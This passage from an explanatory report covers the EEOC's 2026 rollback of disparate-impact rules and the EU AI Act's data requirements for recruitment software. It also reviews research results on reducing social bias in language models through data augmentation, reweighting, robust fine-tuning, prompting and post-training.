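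That reading would protect most screening software, because a vendor can nearly always give a plausible link between a score and the job. Former leaders of federal agencies dispute it. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the two parts of Title VII as compatible and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence that no other justice joined. The opinion guides federal agencies but does not bind the courts.

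In September 2025, the EEOC announced that it would end its investigations of disparate-impact complaints, following an order from President Trump, according to a letter from Representative Scott to its chair. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 on December 8, 2026 to rescind the selection standards in the Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. TrustList is a small website and a weak source for such a large change, but its report fits the EEOC's own agenda. In that agenda, the EEOC had projected a final rule in November, to take effect in January 2027, and stated that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines, according to the National Law Review.

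Rescinding the Guidelines leaves Title VII in force. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and applicants can still sue under it, so Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring their selection rates. New York City has also required bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, and the European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, as Gao and colleagues point out.

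However, evidence may become harder to find. Also on December 8, the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). Investigators had often used these reports to decide which employers to examine. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the commission, says it can still subpoena the figures during an investigation. The reports covered employees but not rejected applicants, so an applicant needs records from the employer or the software company to show directly whether a screening program was at fault.

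## Reducing bias in current language models

Hard debiasing corrects a fixed table of word vectors. Current language models instead compute a new vector for each word in each context, so developers try to reduce bias by changing the training text, the way the model learns from it, or the prompt.

### Swapping words in the training text

Counterfactual data augmentation gives each sentence about one group a matching sentence about another. The developer lists pairs of words, such as "he" and "she", and a program copies each training sentence that contains one of these words, replacing it with the other word of the pair. If the original has a label, such as "toxic", the copy gets the same label. The developer then trains the model on the originals and the copies.

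If 80 sentences about engineers contain "he" and 20 contain "she", adding a copy of each sentence with the pronoun swapped gives 100 of each. This doubles the amount of text to process, and some of the copies will be wrong.

| Original | Copy | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| He is an engineer. | She is an engineer. | None |
| I gave her the report. | I gave his the report. | "Her" can correspond to "him" or "his" |
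| Women live longer than men. | Men live longer than women. | The copy is false |
| The judge wore a black robe. | The judge wore a white robe. | "Black" describes a colour here |

A trained rewriting model may not avoid such mistakes. In *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023) trained one on PANDA, a published collection of rewritten sentences. It matched the score that PANDA's creators had reported, but it changed identity words inconsistently and did badly on race and religion. The team also found errors in PANDA itself, so they went back to replacing words from a list, with a separate tool for gender. This method still made mistakes, such as changing "sir" to "mademoiselle" in a comment addressed to a man.

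Joshi and He found in 2022 that augmentation can also make a model rely more on spurious correlations that the developer wasn't trying to remove, according to *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* by Serrano, Dodge and Smith. A list of identity words doesn't help against dialect bias, because African American English differs from other varieties in grammar as well as vocabulary.

### Balancing a mixture of sources

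Balancing each source separately may not prevent source confounding. In the earlier example, each corpus was negative about groups X and Y at the same rate, so a program that equalises these rates within each source would change nothing. The pooled gap would still be 24 points, because most of the sentences about X come from the more negative corpus. Balancing the total number of sentences about each group doesn't help either, since the pooled text already has 1,000 about each.

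Swapping words would remove this gap, because it also equalises how often each group appears in each source. After swapping, each corpus would have 1,000 sentences about X and 1,000 about Y, and the pooled negative rate would be 40% for both. But the program has to find every mention. If it misses sentences that indicate a group indirectly, through a surname or a neighbourhood, those sentences would still link the group to the source.

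### Reweighting examples

Reweighting changes how much each example counts in training without changing the text. Serrano and colleagues tested it on false links between words and labels. Their method let them correct thousands of these links at once, but they did not study social groups.

One of their datasets, SNLI, contains pairs of sentences, with a label for whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. "Nobody" appears in 2,381 training pairs, and 2,368 of them are contradictions, so a model can learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees the word. The team gave every example a weight and adjusted the weights until, as nearly as possible, each common word satisfied

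weight of examples with the word and a given label ÷ weight of all examples with the word = 1 ÷ number of labels.

If "nobody" were the only word to correct, each of the 13 exceptions would have to count about 364 times as much as each contradiction. In practice, the method had to compromise among 3,866 words.

The table shows the average distance between the labels' shares for a word and their shares in the whole dataset, and the same figure for 200 random two-word phrases. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP whether two questions mean the same thing.

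| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Phrases, before | Phrases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

In three datasets, reweighting made single words more balanced but phrases less balanced. In a fourth, MNLI, it made even single words less balanced. Similarly, a developer who balances "black" and "woman" across toxic and harmless comments could make the phrase "black woman" less balanced.

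The team then fine-tuned a language model, RoBERTa, on the original and reweighted versions of the three datasets. They compared its accuracy on test examples that had the usual label for their words with its accuracy on the exceptions. Reweighting lowered overall accuracy by about a point. After reweighting, the models still did better on the usual examples in SNLI and QQP, with p-values no higher than 0.000012. On QNLI, the evidence of bias was weak before reweighting and disappeared afterward. But small networks trained from scratch on the reweighted data were biased on all three datasets, so pretraining can't be the only cause.

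These p-values show that bias remained but don't measure how much, since they depend on the number of test examples as well as the size of the gap. The exceptions may also be harder or contain more labelling mistakes, in which case even an unbiased model would do worse on them. Still, the result is a reason not to treat balanced counts as proof that a model is unbiased. A model sees less variety in thirteen sentences than in thousands, even if both sets carry the same total weight.

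### Fine-tuning on balanced examples

Elsafoury and colleagues had more success with word swapping in a program that detects toxic comments. They took about 400,000 online comments, each labelled as toxic or not and by the group it targeted, and used 40% for training. They swapped identity words so that all racial groups appeared in the same contexts as each other, and did the same for religious and gender groups. This increased the training set from about 160,000 comments to 382,212. They then fine-tuned three small language models and measured the equal-opportunity gap, here the difference between groups in the share of toxic comments recognised.

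| Model | Gender, original data | Gender, balanced data | Religion, original data | Religion, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.109 | 0.011 |
| BERT | 0.036 | 0.005 | 0.063 | 0.011 |
| RoBERTa | 0.032 | 0.009 | 0.160 | 0.003 |

All three models also became slightly better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. The exception was race, where RoBERTa's equal-opportunity gap between groups widened from 0.011 to 0.038 and BERT did not improve on every measure.

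The test favours the method because the researchers made the test comments with the same kind of word swapping as the training comments. The choice of test set matters a great deal, since BERT's gender gap before debiasing was 0.111 on the original test comments and 0.036 on the balanced ones. The study therefore shows that the models learned to ignore the swapped words, which is useful, but not that they would treat naturally written comments about each group equally.

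The team also tried removing group directions from the models' representations after fine-tuning, much as hard debiasing does with word vectors. Many of the gaps fell to almost zero, but the models could no longer do the task. They scored between 0.42 and 0.52 at separating toxic from harmless comments, where guessing scores 0.5. A fairness score means little without an accuracy score, because a program that guesses also treats every group alike.

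### Training for the worst-served group

Another approach changes the goal of fine-tuning. Training normally minimises the average loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. Suppose 900 sentences about one group have an average loss of 1.0, and 100 about another have an average loss of 3.0. The overall average is 1.2. A change that cuts the larger group's loss to 0.9 but raises the smaller group's to 3.5 lowers the overall average to 1.16, so it counts as an improvement in ordinary training. Distributionally robust optimisation instead minimises the loss of the group with the highest average loss, so the same change counts as a step backwards.

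*Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) adapted this idea to stereotypes. Its method, RobustDebias, uses a small network to sort sentences into groups and concentrates training on the largest losses in each group. This may work because a biased model should assign a low probability to a sentence that contradicts a stereotype, which produces a large loss.

Researchers tested RobustDebias, a fine-tuning method meant to reduce bias, on four BERT-type models. They used 157,076 template sentences about gender, race and religion, with the word for the person hidden. On StereoSet, where 50 means no preference for stereotypes, BERT scored 59.15 after ordinary fine-tuning and 52.25 after RobustDebias. RoBERTa scored 65.13 and 54.91. Neither model lost language ability, measured by how often it prefers a meaningful sentence to a nonsensical one. The method requires each training sentence to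 be labelled with the type of bias it concerns. It also worked less well when sentences about age, disability and body type outnumbered those about the three tested topics, with BERT scoring 56.46.

The comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning on the same templates, not with the original models, so part of the difference may be bias that ordinary fine-tuning added. The paper gives no margins of error. A fall of seven points is much larger than the random variation between the ten copies of Pythia. But the closest rival method, CausalDebias, scored 52.91, less than a point behind, although it left BERT with less language ability. On racial stereotypes in CrowS-Pairs, BERT's score of 56.67 was further from 50 than the scores of all four outside debiasing methods.

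Random variation in training can make some copies of a model less biased than others. A developer could train several and keep the least biased, but the choice would depend on the test. Yahia and colleagues found that the copy closest to 50 on StereoSet was not the closest on CrowS-Pairs.

### Post-training and prompting

Users see a model's answers, not its probabilities. Xu, He and colleagues (2025), in *BiasFreeBench*, therefore compared eight ways of reducing bias in answers. One test uses short questions that can't be answered from the information given. For example, two people share an office, one of whom jogs after work and one of whom uses a wheelchair, and the model has to say who is productive. The other test uses conversations of five turns. In the short questions,

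bias-free score = (answers against the stereotype + answers that don't choose) ÷ all answers.

The table gives average scores, in per cent, for the four models that the team tested with every method.

| Method | Procedure | Short questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.0 | 68.9 |
| Self-awareness | Add a warning about bias to the prompt | 66.1 | 91.4 |
| Self-reflection | Ask the model to remove bias from its first answer | 75.5 | 86.5 |
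| Self-help | Have the model rewrite the prompt before answering | 88.4 | 76.3 |
| Chain of thought | Ask for step-by-step reasoning that avoids bias | 81.2 | 95.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Train on answers that go against stereotypes | 56.0 | 73.8 |
| Preference training | Train on pairs of stereotyped and opposite answers | 62.2 | 73.9 |
| Safe RLHF | Reward helpful answers and penalise harmful ones | 44.2 | 59.5 |
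| Task vector | Train a biased copy, then subtract what it learned | 82.8 | 74.5 |

Prompting usually worked better than training. Chain-of-thought prompting scored highest for all seven models in the study in conversations, and for five of them on short questions. Self-help had problems with long conversations, where rewriting sometimes changed the question, and 3.81% of the answers no longer fitted the original question. Self-help and self-reflection also require running the model twice.

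The task vector harmed general ability the most, cutting Llama 3.1's accuracy on COPA, a two-choice test of everyday reasoning, from 94% to 60%, not far above guessing. The other training methods hardly changed general ability. Xu and colleagues suspect that Safe RLHF lowered the bias-free score because its reward for helpfulness made models more decisive, and so less likely to decline to choose.

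A model would score 100% by always declining to answer or by always guessing against the stereotype, although that guess is as unfounded as the stereotyped one. Since none of the short questions had a clear answer, the test can't show whether a prompt also makes a model decline when it should answer. The team tested general ability only after training, not with the debiasing prompts, so whether the prompts reduce it is largely unknown.

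The comparison also favours prompts because they included direct warnings about bias, while three of the training methods used StereoSet examples that look nothing like the test questions. One such example describes a physicist as "a young woman with perfect vision". Larger or better-matched training sets might reduce bias more. Prompts that work on a test can also fail in practice, as Karvonen and Marks found when they added realistic details to hiring prompts.

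*Aligning to What?* (2025) tested how preference training affects bias towards African American English and Standard American English. The biases from pretraining largely persisted when the researchers changed the base model, used other preference data or trained for three passes instead of one. Training only on preference data translated into African American English moved the model's associations slightly further towards the dialect than training on a mixture of the two varieties. Longer training might therefore have a larger effect, but the study did not show this.

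### Associations that answers don't reveal

A model can answer without visible bias and still represent groups differently inside. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, looked for such differences in three small open models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They gave each model sentences from self-described experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and from novices. Subtracting the average internal vector for the novices from that for the experts gave an expertise direction, e. The expertise score of a new prompt is

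E = h · e ÷ ‖e‖,

where h is the model's internal vector at the end of the prompt.

They then asked 100 questions about each of 20 occupations and added a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman." The scores varied with race, gender and income, although these don't indicate a person's expertise. The reading level of the answers varied much less, and it changed with income but hardly with race or gender.

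In a second experiment, the models decided whether to hire applicants for an IT job, based on 111 résumés with different names. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups, but expertise scores did. Adding the expertise direction to Gemma-2-2B's internal vectors raised its hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 24.8%. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests underestimate the associations a model encodes.

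The result resembles Gonen and Goldberg's finding that stereotypes survive in debiased word vectors, and it has a similar weakness. The small natural differences between groups may not change a decision, even though a large artificial push along the expertise direction can. With 111 résumés, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference in hiring. In Llama-3-8B, rejected applicants often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, so the score doesn't simply measure what drives that model's decisions.

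The differences also don't follow a single stereotype. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian ones, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The study is good evidence that equal outputs don't imply equal representations, but it is still unclear whether the hidden differences would ever harm an applicant.

### Does post-training change bias?

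The evidence on post-training seems contradictory. Thaler and colleagues found that it greatly increased the share of women in a model's output, while Yahia and colleagues found that it left stereotyped preferences almost unchanged. The first study used OLMo 7B and the second mainly used the smaller OLMo 2 1B, but the studies differ more in what they measured.

Suppose a model writes 80% of nurses and 10% of carpenters as women, and post-training triples the odds of a woman in every occupation. The shares rise to 92% and 25%, so a study that counts women would report a large change. But the odds that a nurse is a woman are still 36 times the odds for a carpenter, the same as before post-training.

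Yahia and colleagues' test is closer to the second comparison. Both sentences in a pair name the same group and differ only in how they describe it. If post-training makes the word "she" more likely everywhere, both sentences become more likely, and the preference between them need not change. Both results can therefore be true. Thaler and colleagues also found that the order of occupations stayed largely the same.

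Models also differ in their bias before post-training. OLMo 7B under-represented women at that stage. Gadhia and colleagues found that the later Olmo 3 base model over-represented women relative to the US workforce in nearly all of 84 occupations, though they used different prompts.

Post-training can also create a difference that neither test would detect. The model wrote about more women by default, but when Gadhia and colleagues stated the worker's gender in the prompt, post-training added more variety to the stories about men. Their content became more varied by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women, the increase was 0.27 after fine-tuning and not significant after the later steps.

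### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for the data behind high-risk systems, which include recruitment software. Article 10, as adopted in 2024, requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers, the companies that develop such systems, must examine the data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The article emphasises systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, a description that would fit some models trained on their own text.

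These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for recruitment systems on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The duties will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment software, and from August 2, 2028 to systems built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms the 2027 date.

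Checking for racial bias usually requires data on race, which EU privacy law restricts. The law amending the EU AI Act extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Under Article 10, a combination of datasets can meet the standard for representative data even if no single dataset does. This is sensible when the sources fill one another's gaps, but a provider that checks only the combined data can miss source confounding. A company that builds recruitment software on another firm's language model may be unable to check each source separately because it never sees the pretraining data.
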